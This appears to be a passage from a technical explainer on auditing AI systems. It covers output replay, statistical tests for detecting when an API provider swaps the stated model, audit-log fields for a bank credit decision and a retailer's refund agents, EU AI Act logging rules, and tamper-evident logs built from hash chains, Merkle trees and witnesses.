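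The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The lab showed that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed the differences on these chips, which do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order.

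The main cause is how busy the server is. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The lab, quoted in Willison (2025), says this happens on other kinds of processor too. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

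The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, though the software ran more slowly. This makes exact replay possible, but only if the operator was already using the modified software when the customer made the request. If the operator adopted it after March, rerunning a March request with it gives a repeatable answer that may differ from the one the customer received.

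For answers from ordinary software, an auditor can use tolerance-based replay. The auditor feeds the model the recorded answer one token at a time, rather than having it write a new one, and checks how highly it scores each recorded token. If the model ranks 298 of 300 tokens first and the other two a very close second, rounding is a plausible explanation. If it ranks 40 of them well below first place, the answer probably came from another version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a related method, Token-DiFR, which compares output with that of a trusted copy at temperature zero or with the same random seed.

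The auditor has to set the tolerance by replaying answers from a version known to be right. A tolerance wide enough to allow for different chips may also let through a slightly altered model. Replaying an agent also requires the original results from its tools, because the order database will have changed since March. A successful replay shows only that the recorded version could have produced the recorded answer, so the log has to contain the answer itself.

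### When another company hosts the model

If the retailer rents its model, it cannot hash the weights, so its manifest can contain only the provider's name for the version and whatever else the provider discloses. The retailer should at least request a pinned snapshot, a dated version that the provider promises not to change, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to newer models. It should also record when the provider plans to retire the snapshot, because replay will be impossible after that.

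*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have no practical way to verify that a pinned version stays the same. Changes may also be accidental, like the faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests that use only a service's responses. Some test whether the service runs the stated model, which requires a trusted copy for comparison and so works mainly for open-weight models. Others test whether the service has changed since an earlier date, which also works for closed models.

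**Is it the stated model?** Auditors can use the 2024 test by Gao and colleagues to answer either question. For each of 25 prompts, the test collects about ten answers from the service and as many from a reference copy, then compares them token by token. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the service and the reference copy probably differ. In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of alterations such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text.

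A provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* by mixing answers from a large model with answers from a compressed version of it. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, the 2024 test did no better than chance. Comparing texts at temperature zero didn't work either, because across 100 prompts, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

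Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sent each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the service and 100 times to their own copy of the model. They scored each answer by how predictable its wording was under their copy, then ranked the service's answer among the others. If the models are the same, that answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so a cluster of ranks suggests a different model. Averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100%, the test detected models compressed to 4 bits per weight 39% to 64% of the time. It detected 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach 5% by chance.

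These tests can flag honest providers, because they run the same model with different settings. In one of Zhu and colleagues' trials, the 2024 test flagged a service every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets its alarm threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties. When it recalibrated the two earlier tests in the same way, neither detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

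API-TAIL measures each answer's surprise, meaning how improbable the answer is under a trusted copy of the stated model. Each answer's score is *z* = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation. The test first finds the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall, which removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one set of trials, it raised an alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers scored above 3. If a provider substituted another model for 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200 would come from that model.

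Across 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. On short answers from one provider, the test caught it 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. On long answers from another provider, the detection rate never exceeded 7%.

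Repeating the test catches more substitutions but also raises more false alarms. Four independent audits with a 33% detection rate would catch the substitution at least once about 80% of the time (1 − 0.67⁴). For the honest service with the highest false-alarm rate in those trials, 3.5%, four audits would produce at least one false alarm about 13% of the time (1 − 0.965⁴).

Detecting that an AI service has changed can be much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent services the letter "x" and recorded the scores for the most likely first tokens of the reply. They monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They could not confirm the causes. Two providers said they could not share details, and two others did not reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned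 the scores that the method needs.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement by using the near-ties that make replay difficult. They looked for prompts that returned different first tokens when they were repeated at temperature zero. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one token appears. They sent five such prompts three times each. If each prompt has two equally likely tokens, an unchanged model has a 1/4 chance of giving the same token all three times for one prompt, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so for all five (0.25⁵).

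Researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Customers who had not read the notice could have kept using the old name without knowing the model had changed.

| Test | Question | What the auditor needs | Reported cost |
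|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (2024) | Either | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity test (2025) | Stated model? | A trusted copy | 100 requests, plus 10,000 local answers |
| Log-probability tracking (2025) | Any change? | Token scores from the service | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Border-input tracking (2026) | Any change? | Text only, and prompts with near-ties | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
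| API-TAIL (2026) | Stated model? | A trusted copy | Under $0.16 per audit, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics chip |

At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which both yearly figures assume, hourly checks with the 2024 test would cost $146 a year. On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes, log-probability tracking would rank a changed model above an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the 2024 test and 50% for guessing.

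Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest provider could also recognise a repeated "x" and send it to the genuine model, which is why Zhu and colleagues and Mei and colleagues used ordinary-looking requests. An alarm from the change detectors could result from a new model or a new chip, so the retailer should respond by rerunning its own tests of the €500 rule.

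A cooperative provider could offer stronger evidence. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one system, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. A faster option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which code and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one and found that throughput fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The retailer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and would still need a published hash of the right weights to compare with the statement.

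## What an AI audit log should record

A version manifest identifies the system that was running, but an auditor also needs the audit log to find out what that system did in a particular case. The log should record the input, the version that handled it, the output, which controls ran and their results, who approved or overrode the output, and what happened next.

Each question an audit must answer needs at least one field in the log. If an operator starts with what its software already records, the log may contain many error codes and processing times, which help engineers repair a server, but no record of who approved a payment.

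### A credit decision

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The bank declines applicants above 25%, and a loan officer reviews every score within 10 percentage points of that limit. The record of one application might look like this:

| Question | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| What came in? | Application A-30917, 3 March, 10:14:02 UTC. Loan of €8,000 over 48 months. Income €2,900 a month, existing debt payments €1,160 a month, one missed payment. Hash of the credit bureau's report: 6fa1 |
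| Which version? | Manifest 8e47, which includes the 25% limit |
| What came out? | Estimated risk 31%, recommendation to decline |
| Why? | Average risk 12%; debt payments +11 points; missed payment +9; time in current job −1 |
| Which controls ran? | Identity check: passed. Input range check: passed. Review rule: triggered, 6 points from the limit |
| Who approved or overrode? | Officer 42, authorised up to €10,000, opened the case at 11:02 and approved the loan at 11:09. Reason: the missed payment was a bank error, letter attached |
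| What happened next? | Loan paid out on 5 March. Added a year later: no missed payments |

The reasons are SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score (12 + 11 + 9 − 1 = 31). They explain how the model reached 31%, which may still be a poor estimate.

The log includes the checks that passed because an empty field could mean either that the identity check found nothing wrong or that it never ran. The bank adds the loan's outcome as a new entry with the same application number, so nobody has to edit the original.

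The officer's row needs the most detail. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. An auditor needs the reviewer's name and authority, the triggers for intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The two times in the officer's row help to expose missing oversight. If officer 42 had approved 60 cases in ten minutes, the log would show an average of ten seconds per case.

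### An agent that hands work to another agent

An agent's run involves several programs, each writing its own entries. Correlation identifiers connect them. Every program copies the same run number into its entries, and each entry also names the earlier entry that caused it. Here is run R-48213, in which the retailer's refund agent passes an approved claim to a separate payment agent on 14 May:

| Entry | Caused by | Time (UTC) | Recorded by | Event |
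|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 14:02:10.2 | Gateway | Customer 7731 claims €740 for a damaged dishwasher and attaches two photos |
| 2 | 1 | 14:02:11.0 | Refund agent, manifest 84d0 | Calls the model, which requests the order details |
| 3 | 2 | 14:02:11.9 | Order database | Returns order 5519: €740, delivered 9 May |
| 4 | 3 | 14:02:13.4 | Refund agent, manifest 84d0 | Calls the model, which proposes a €740 refund |
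| 5 | 4 | 14:02:13.5 | Approval rule | Amount is above €500; holds the payment and alerts an employee |
| 6 | 5 | 14:09:40.3 | Approval queue | Employee 218, who opened the claim at 14:08:55, approves €740. The queue creates approval code k7Qm |
| 7 | 6 | 14:09:40.6 | Refund agent, manifest 84d0 | Instructs the payment agent: "Pay €740 to the original card, approval k7Qm" |
| 8 | 7 | 14:09:40.1 | Payment agent, manifest 2c9f | Requests a €740 payment from the bank, quoting k7Qm |
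| 9 | 8 | 14:09:42.0 | Bank connection | Bank accepts, payment reference 66120 |
| 10 | 9 | 03:10:00.0, 15 May | Nightly comparison | Finds the €740 on the bank's own list |

Entries 2 and 4 would also contain the full prompt and answer, or point to stored copies. Entry 7 has to contain the instruction word for word, because the payment agent acted on that text without seeing the customer's claim. If the payment agent had used a new run number, the auditor would find a payment with no claim or approval linked to it.

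The payment agent contacted the bank after the employee approved the refund, because the payment request contains a random code that did not exist until the approval. The timestamps put the contact 0.2 seconds before the approval, which would breach the €500 rule if the clocks were right, so the payment agent's clock must be slow. It is at least half a second behind the refund agent's, since the instruction came first.

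Clocks on different machines always disagree slightly. If each stays within 50 milliseconds of the true time, two entries from different machines must be more than 100 milliseconds apart for their timestamps alone to show which came first. Links between entries show their order without relying on clocks. Recording every time in UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) also avoids confusion in autumn, when the clocks go back and one hour of local time occurs twice.

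### Gateways, applications and samples

The retailer can record events inside the application or at a gateway, a server that customers' requests and calls to the model pass through. The gateway records every model call it carries, even if a programmer forgot to log it, and a separate team can run it. It cannot record the employee opening the claim or the approval rule holding the payment. The application can record both, but only if somebody wrote the code to do so, and whoever added goodwill credits in February might not have written it.

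Keeping logs at both the gateway and the application lets an auditor compare them. If the gateway log has 20,000 run numbers for a day and the application log has 19,940, the auditor has 60 runs to investigate. The comparison has to match run numbers rather than count entries, because a single run can call the model many times. A gateway may store messages before a filter has removed personal data, so its log needs stricter access rules.

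Engineers often save money by keeping only a sample of runs. This works well for measuring something common, such as the average response time, but poorly for finding rare breaches. In March, 40 payments lacked approval. A random 1% sample of runs would have about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of missing all 40, and a 10% sample would have about a 1.5% chance. Keeping every run that raised an error would not help, because the goodwill credits raised none. Sampling single entries instead of whole runs is worse, because it breaks the links between entries.

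Summaries also lose information. A daily total of 1,000 approvals doesn't show which payments were approved. A model-written summary such as "refund paid after approval" may be wrong, and nobody can check it once the original text is gone. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI system logging, acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. An auditor who has the original entries can still investigate questions that nobody thought of when the system was built.

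### What developers log in practice

In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub. They identified 20 software libraries for measuring or improving fairness, privacy, explainability and security, found 5,733 places where the projects' code called these libraries, and classified each call by hand. Privacy accounted for 89.3% of the calls and fairness for 2.1%.

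They also read 382 discussions of bugs and feature requests, sampled at random from 44,877 in a wider set of projects. Only 31 (8.1%) concerned any of these principles.

The researchers found that developers commonly logged a model's performance but not the measures an auditor of these principles would need. The missing measures included SHAP values, comparisons of outcomes between groups, and epsilon and delta, two numbers that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The researchers proposed a list of measures to log and asked 2,735 contributors to the 85 projects for their views. Only 22 replied, so the survey is weak support for the list.

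The call counts are only a rough guide to priorities, because one project can call a privacy library hundreds of times while another runs a thorough fairness test with a single call. Open-source projects may also log less than a bank does. Still, the researchers chose projects with some sign of interest in these principles, which makes the missing measures more significant.

Some of the missing measures describe many decisions, so they cannot go into a single entry. The bank could calculate them later if each entry contained the right data. Suppose the bank approves 300 of 500 applicants under 30 and 400 of 500 older ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The record of application A-30917 has no age, so an auditor could not calculate this gap from such records. The bank could keep ages in a separate file with restricted access and link them to the records by application number.

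The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act allows operators of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process data on ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so an auditor who wants to check the bias calculation has to do so before the data are deleted.

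In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a review of a related field, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 studies of robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. They treat logs as one kind of evidence, alongside test results and documentation, for a claim that holds only under stated conditions. When they asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, 81.2% of the ratings were favourable, and the comments led them to add a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers.

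This is a reason for the bank to log the state of the services its model depends on. If the credit bureau's server fails and the software fills in an average value, the log entry should record that, or the auditor will blame the model for a poor estimate. The survey measured what practitioners consider relevant, and Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested the requirements in real audits.

### What EU law requires

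Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

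Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls. If the bank rents its credit model from a software company that hosts the model, the company may hold the record of inputs and scores while the bank holds only the officer's decision. Neither article gives the bank a right to the company's records, so the bank should secure that right in the contract.

The 2026 amendment postponed all three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include National Law Review's example of credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that launches its model in November 2027 could therefore run it for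 years without these duties if its design doesn't change significantly.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the EU AI Act does not list the data to record for most systems. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

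The three articles also do not specify a file format, shared run numbers or clock accuracy, and they do not mention hashes, signatures or any other safeguard against alteration. An operator could satisfy their wording with a text file that its administrators can edit, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirement may demand more. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, and these guidelines could fill some of the gaps.

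### Standards for log entries

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, offers more detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage but was not yet finished. In the 2025 version, an entry can include a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, a code for the event type, the data and a severity level. The draft divides logging triggers into those from normal operation (such as a user's request or a software error), automated monitoring (such as a detected attack or drift) and human oversight.

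Many of its provisions are flexible. It recommends timestamps but doesn't require them, and it requires links between entries only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The documentation duties are stricter. The operator must justify its choice of events and the accuracy of any timestamps, and must state how the system reacts to problems such as the log's memory filling up. For the refund agent, the operator must state whether the agent would then refuse new claims or pay refunds without recording them.

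A companion European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026, prEN 18229-1), links the technical work to the AI Act. The draft, which went out for comment in May 2026, covers the events needed for each purpose in Article 12, repeated review of which events to log, and the retention and protection of logs. If the EU formally cites the finished standard, operators that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

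OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, already gives software teams a more practical format. It represents a run as a "trace" made up of linked "spans", much like the linked entries in run R-48213. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens, the tool called and the agent involved. The same program can then read records from a gateway and an application made by different companies.

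The conventions' defaults suit engineers better than auditors. They make the text of prompts, answers and tool results optional, since it may contain personal data. The retailer would also have to add its own fields for the manifest hash and the employee's approval. At the end of 2025, the project still classed the conventions as in development, so names could change. An operator should therefore record which version its logs follow.

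### Storing a million runs a month

Suppose the retailer's agents complete one million runs a month, and each run calls the model eight times. A model has no memory between calls, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time. Assume the system prompt and tool descriptions take up 12 kilobytes (KB), and each call adds 3 KB of new text, including the answer. The first call then involves 15 KB, the eighth involves 36 KB, and all eight together involve 204 KB. With 20 log entries of 1 KB each for times, identifiers and decisions, a full record of one run takes 224 KB.

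Most of that is repetition. If the log stores the system prompt once per version and each new piece of text once, a run needs only 24 KB of text and 20 KB of entries. Photos are another matter. If a quarter of customers attach two photos of 2 megabytes each, the average is 1 megabyte per run. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte (GB) per month, the bills are:

| What the retailer keeps | New data per month | Monthly bill with six months kept | Monthly bill with seven years kept |
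|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of every model call | 224 GB | $27 | $376 |
| Each piece of text once | 44 GB | $5 | $74 |
| Entries with hashes instead of text | 20 GB | $2 | $34 |
| Photos, in addition | 1,000 GB | $120 | $1,680 |

Services that make logs searchable cost more. At $1 per GB loaded, the full text would add $224 a month and the version without repetition would add $44. Both are small sums for a company that handles a million claims, so cost is a poor reason to discard text or keep only a sample. Privacy is a better reason, because the text contains customers' names, addresses and complaints.

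The retailer should keep full copies of the prompts, answers, instructions between agents, tool results and approvals, because an auditor needs to read them. A hash is enough for material that another system already stores, such as photos in the claims archive. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that a photo is the one the agent received, but only if the archive keeps the photo for as long as the log keeps the hash.

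Hashing also does little to hide short pieces of data. A computer can hash all one billion nine-digit phone numbers in seconds and look for a match. An operator that replaces phone numbers with hashes should use a keyed hash, because nobody can test guesses against it without the secret key.

datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a legal baseline for planning how long to keep logs. For auditing, it is often too short. An auditor who arrives in January to test a control over the previous year would find nothing from before July. The bank needs longer still. If its model predicts whether customers will miss payments within a year, deleting the predictions after six months makes it impossible to compare them with what happened.

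Data protection law, however, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need them. The retailer could keep the full text for 15 months, which covers the year being audited and three months to carry out the audit, then delete it and keep the amounts, versions and approvals for longer. It should suspend deletion for any run that is part of a complaint or an investigation.

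## How a log is made tamper-evident

The retailer's engineers run the servers that store the refund agent's audit log, so some of them can probably edit it. Suppliers usually sell one of two kinds of "immutable" log as the remedy, and only the second is tamper-evident in the strict sense. The first uses storage that blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting a record before a set date. People can still alter the second, but its hashes let anyone who checks them detect the change.

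An operator can use both storage rules and hashes, which have different weaknesses. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires hardware, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. But write-once storage does little for an outside auditor who receives only a copy of the log, because the copy may differ from the original.

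### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

H is a public formula such as SHA-256. Suppose the log for 12 May contains four payments, including the €620 that the agent paid a business customer without approval. In June, someone changes that entry to "approved by employee 218". The hashes below are again invented and shortened.

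| Entry | Event | Hash on 12 May | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €120 paid, no approval needed | 4c1a | 4c1a |
| 2 | €620 paid without approval | b7e0 | **09d3** |
| 3 | €85 paid, no approval needed | 2f96 | **e15b** |
| 4 | €740 paid, approved by employee 305 | d348 | **7ac2** |

If the editor changes only the text of entry 2, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 09d3, which doesn't match the b7e0 stored in the file. If the editor also replaces b7e0 with 09d3, the hash stored in entry 3 no longer matches, because it depends on b7e0. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

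Anyone who holds the whole log can do that, since an ordinary computer calculates millions of hashes a second. The right-hand column is a valid chain, so an auditor who first sees the log in July would find no fault in it.

To detect the edit, the auditor needs a record that left the retailer's control before the edit was made, such as a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's size and top hash (in a chain, the latest hash) at a given moment, here "four entries, d348, 12 May, 18:00". If the auditor received that checkpoint on 12 May, a chain with 7ac2 at entry 4 cannot match it. Entries added after the last checkpoint are not protected. If the retailer writes a fifth entry at 18:30 and deletes it at 18:40, the remaining chain still matches the checkpoint.

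The retailer signs the checkpoint with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. This prevents the retailer from denying that it issued the checkpoint and the auditor from forging one. The retailer can still sign a second version, but two signed checkpoints with the same size and different hashes prove misconduct.

### Keys that an intruder cannot wind back

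Schneier and Kelsey wanted to protect entries on a machine that is seldom in contact with anyone, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank now and then. Their design starts with a secret key, A₀, which the machine shares with a trusted computer. For each entry, the machine uses its current key to compute a tag that nobody can produce without the key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

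Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it has written entry 500. The intruder finds A₅₀₁ but cannot feasibly reverse the hash to get A₅₀₀, so any change to the first 500 entries leaves a wrong tag. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can recompute every key and check every tag. If the intruder deletes the last 100 entries instead, the log will have a gap or lack a valid closing entry when the trusted computer next reads it. The design cannot protect anything written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine records.

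*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives formal definitions and proofs for this kind of protection, in which stealing the current key doesn't compromise earlier records. For logs, this property is called forward integrity.

A log protected this way has limits as audit evidence. The trusted computer knows the starting key, A₀, so it could forge the log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that designs with a shared key therefore don't allow public auditing, and that earlier public-key designs are resource-intensive for both the machine and the verifier. The bigger problem is that forward integrity assumes the machine ran the scheme correctly until someone broke in. A retailer that planned from the beginning to rewrite its log could keep a copy of A₀.

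In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) instead distrust the log's keeper from the first entry onwards and rely on auditors who regularly demand proofs. Those proofs need to be short, or auditors won't ask for them often enough.

### Proofs from a Merkle tree

To verify that Tuesday's checkpoint in a hash chain follows from Monday's, an auditor has to process every entry in between. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this.

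In a log of eight entries, the bottom row of the tree contains the entries' hashes, h1 to h8. Hashing each neighbouring pair together gives the four hashes in the row above, h1–2, h3–4, h5–6 and h7–8. Hashing those in pairs gives h1–4 and h5–8, and hashing these two together gives the top hash, which goes into the checkpoint. If someone changes a comma in entry 3, then h3, h3–4, h1–4 and the top hash all change.

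Suppose the auditor has the checkpoint and a copy of entry 3, and wants to know whether that entry was in the log. The retailer answers with an inclusion proof of three hashes:

| Step | The retailer supplies | The auditor computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | h3, from the entry itself |
| 2 | h4 | h3–4 = H(h3, h4) |
| 3 | h1–2 | h1–4 = H(h1–2, h3–4) |
| 4 | h5–8 | Top hash = H(h1–4, h5–8) |

If the result equals the top hash in the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the retailer signed it. The auditor does not need to see the other seven entries, which may concern other customers. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the three hashes in the proof take up 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

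A consistency proof shows that the retailer has only added to the log since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the auditor also has a checkpoint from when the log had six entries and its top hash was H(h1–4, h5–6). The retailer supplies h1–4, h5–6 and h7–8. The auditor uses the first two to rebuild the old top hash, and all three to rebuild the new one, H(h1–4, H(h5–6, h7–8)). If both match their checkpoints, the first six entries are the same in both versions. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an upper limit for the length of such proofs, which is 21 hashes for the log of 1,048,576 entries.

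Their specification also requires the software to put a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without those bytes, a cheat could join h1 and h2 and present the result as a log entry, since its hash would be h1–2, which is in the tree.

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on system messages from 13 of their department's servers. They collected four million messages over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. A proof that a randomly chosen message was in that log took up about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. On one processor core, the prototype added 1,750 messages a second. Signing a checkpoint after every message used 83% of the processing time, and the rate would rise to 10,500 messages a second if other hardware did the signing. The prototype could produce 8,600 proofs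 a second for recent messages held in memory, but only 32 a second for messages chosen from anywhere on the disk.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for the retailer. One million runs a month with 20 entries each come to about eight entries a second, and computers are faster than they were in 2009. The prototype's tree added 170 bytes per message, nearly as much as the messages themselves, which were about 175 bytes each. The same overhead would add 17% to the retailer's 1 KB entries.

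The retailer also wants to delete old text for privacy reasons. A Merkle tree still works if the deleted entry's hash stays in place, but an auditor who finds only a hash cannot tell whether the retailer was allowed to delete the entry. Crosby and Wallach propose giving every hash in the tree a label that summarises the entries below it, such as "includes a payment above €500", and hashing the labels too. If the retailer's rule is to keep all such payments, it can delete any branch whose label shows that it contains none, as long as it keeps the branch's hash and label for the auditor to check.

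In one test, the program deleted everything except one server's messages from the four-million-message log. It took 14 seconds to produce the remaining file, which was 2.29% of the original size. However, the operator has to choose the labels when it starts the log and cannot change them if a complaint arrives a year later, so the retailer would still need a separate list of runs that it must not delete.

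### Two readers, two logs

A dishonest operator can defeat all these proofs with a split-view attack, in which it keeps two logs and shows them to different people. The retailer might show its internal auditor a log in which the €620 payment has no approval, and an outside auditor a log in which employee 218 approved it. Both auditors receive signed checkpoints and valid proofs, because each log is consistent with itself.

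Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split gets past the checks in their specification, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. An earlier draft, *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, stated instead that people could efficiently detect a split by comparing top hashes and consistency proofs. This works if they make the comparison, but the two auditors may not know of each other.

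A witness, an independent party that keeps the last checkpoint it signed for a log, makes the comparison for them. When the operator presents a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and countersigns only if the proof is correct. It needs only hashes and sizes, so it learns nothing about customers. It also cannot tell whether an entry was true when the retailer wrote it.

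The auditors then accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose the auditors require signatures from three of five witnesses. To get two conflicting checkpoints accepted, the retailer needs three signatures on each, six in all, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. If the auditors required only two signatures, the retailer could show one log to two witnesses and the other log to another two, and deceive everyone without any witness misbehaving. Requiring all five would be safest against collusion, but then a single witness with a broken server could hold up every checkpoint.

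Less formal methods can have a similar effect. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the programs that write to the log pass each checkpoint to several auditors, who compare what they receive. Schneier and Kelsey suggested in 1998 that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that anyone rewriting one machine's history would also have to alter the other machines' logs.

### Certificate Transparency and its broken logs

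Public logs of this kind already protect web browsing. When a browser connects to a website, it checks the site's certificate, a statement by a certification authority that an encryption key belongs to that site. If an authority issues a certificate to an impostor, the site's owner may never find out. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Browsers can reject certificates that come without receipts, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request.

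The logs make it hard for an authority to issue a bad certificate secretly, but they don't prevent it from issuing one. The rule about receipts gives authorities a reason to use the logs. The retailer could copy that rule by setting its payment software to block any refund above €500 that lacks a signed receipt for the approval entry.

In this system, a single wrong bit can make a log impossible to repair. On 30 June 2021, Google's monitoring found an error in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. O'Brien (2021) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that one bit had flipped in one stored hash, after more than 65 million entries. The log had already signed top hashes that depended on the wrong value, so the tree would no longer match those signatures if DigiCert corrected it. But if the wrong value stayed, the entry would never match its hash, and finding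 other data to fit that hash would require breaking the hash formula. O'Brien saw no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, and noted that a hardware fault or even a cosmic ray can flip a bit.

Three weeks later, Chrome stopped accepting new receipts from the log. Older certificates carried receipts from more than one log and stayed valid as long as at least one of the other logs was still in service. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) predicted no effect on web users.

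Other logs have failed too. DigiCert (2020) shut one down because intruders might have obtained its signing key. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the retirement of another after unrecoverable errors.

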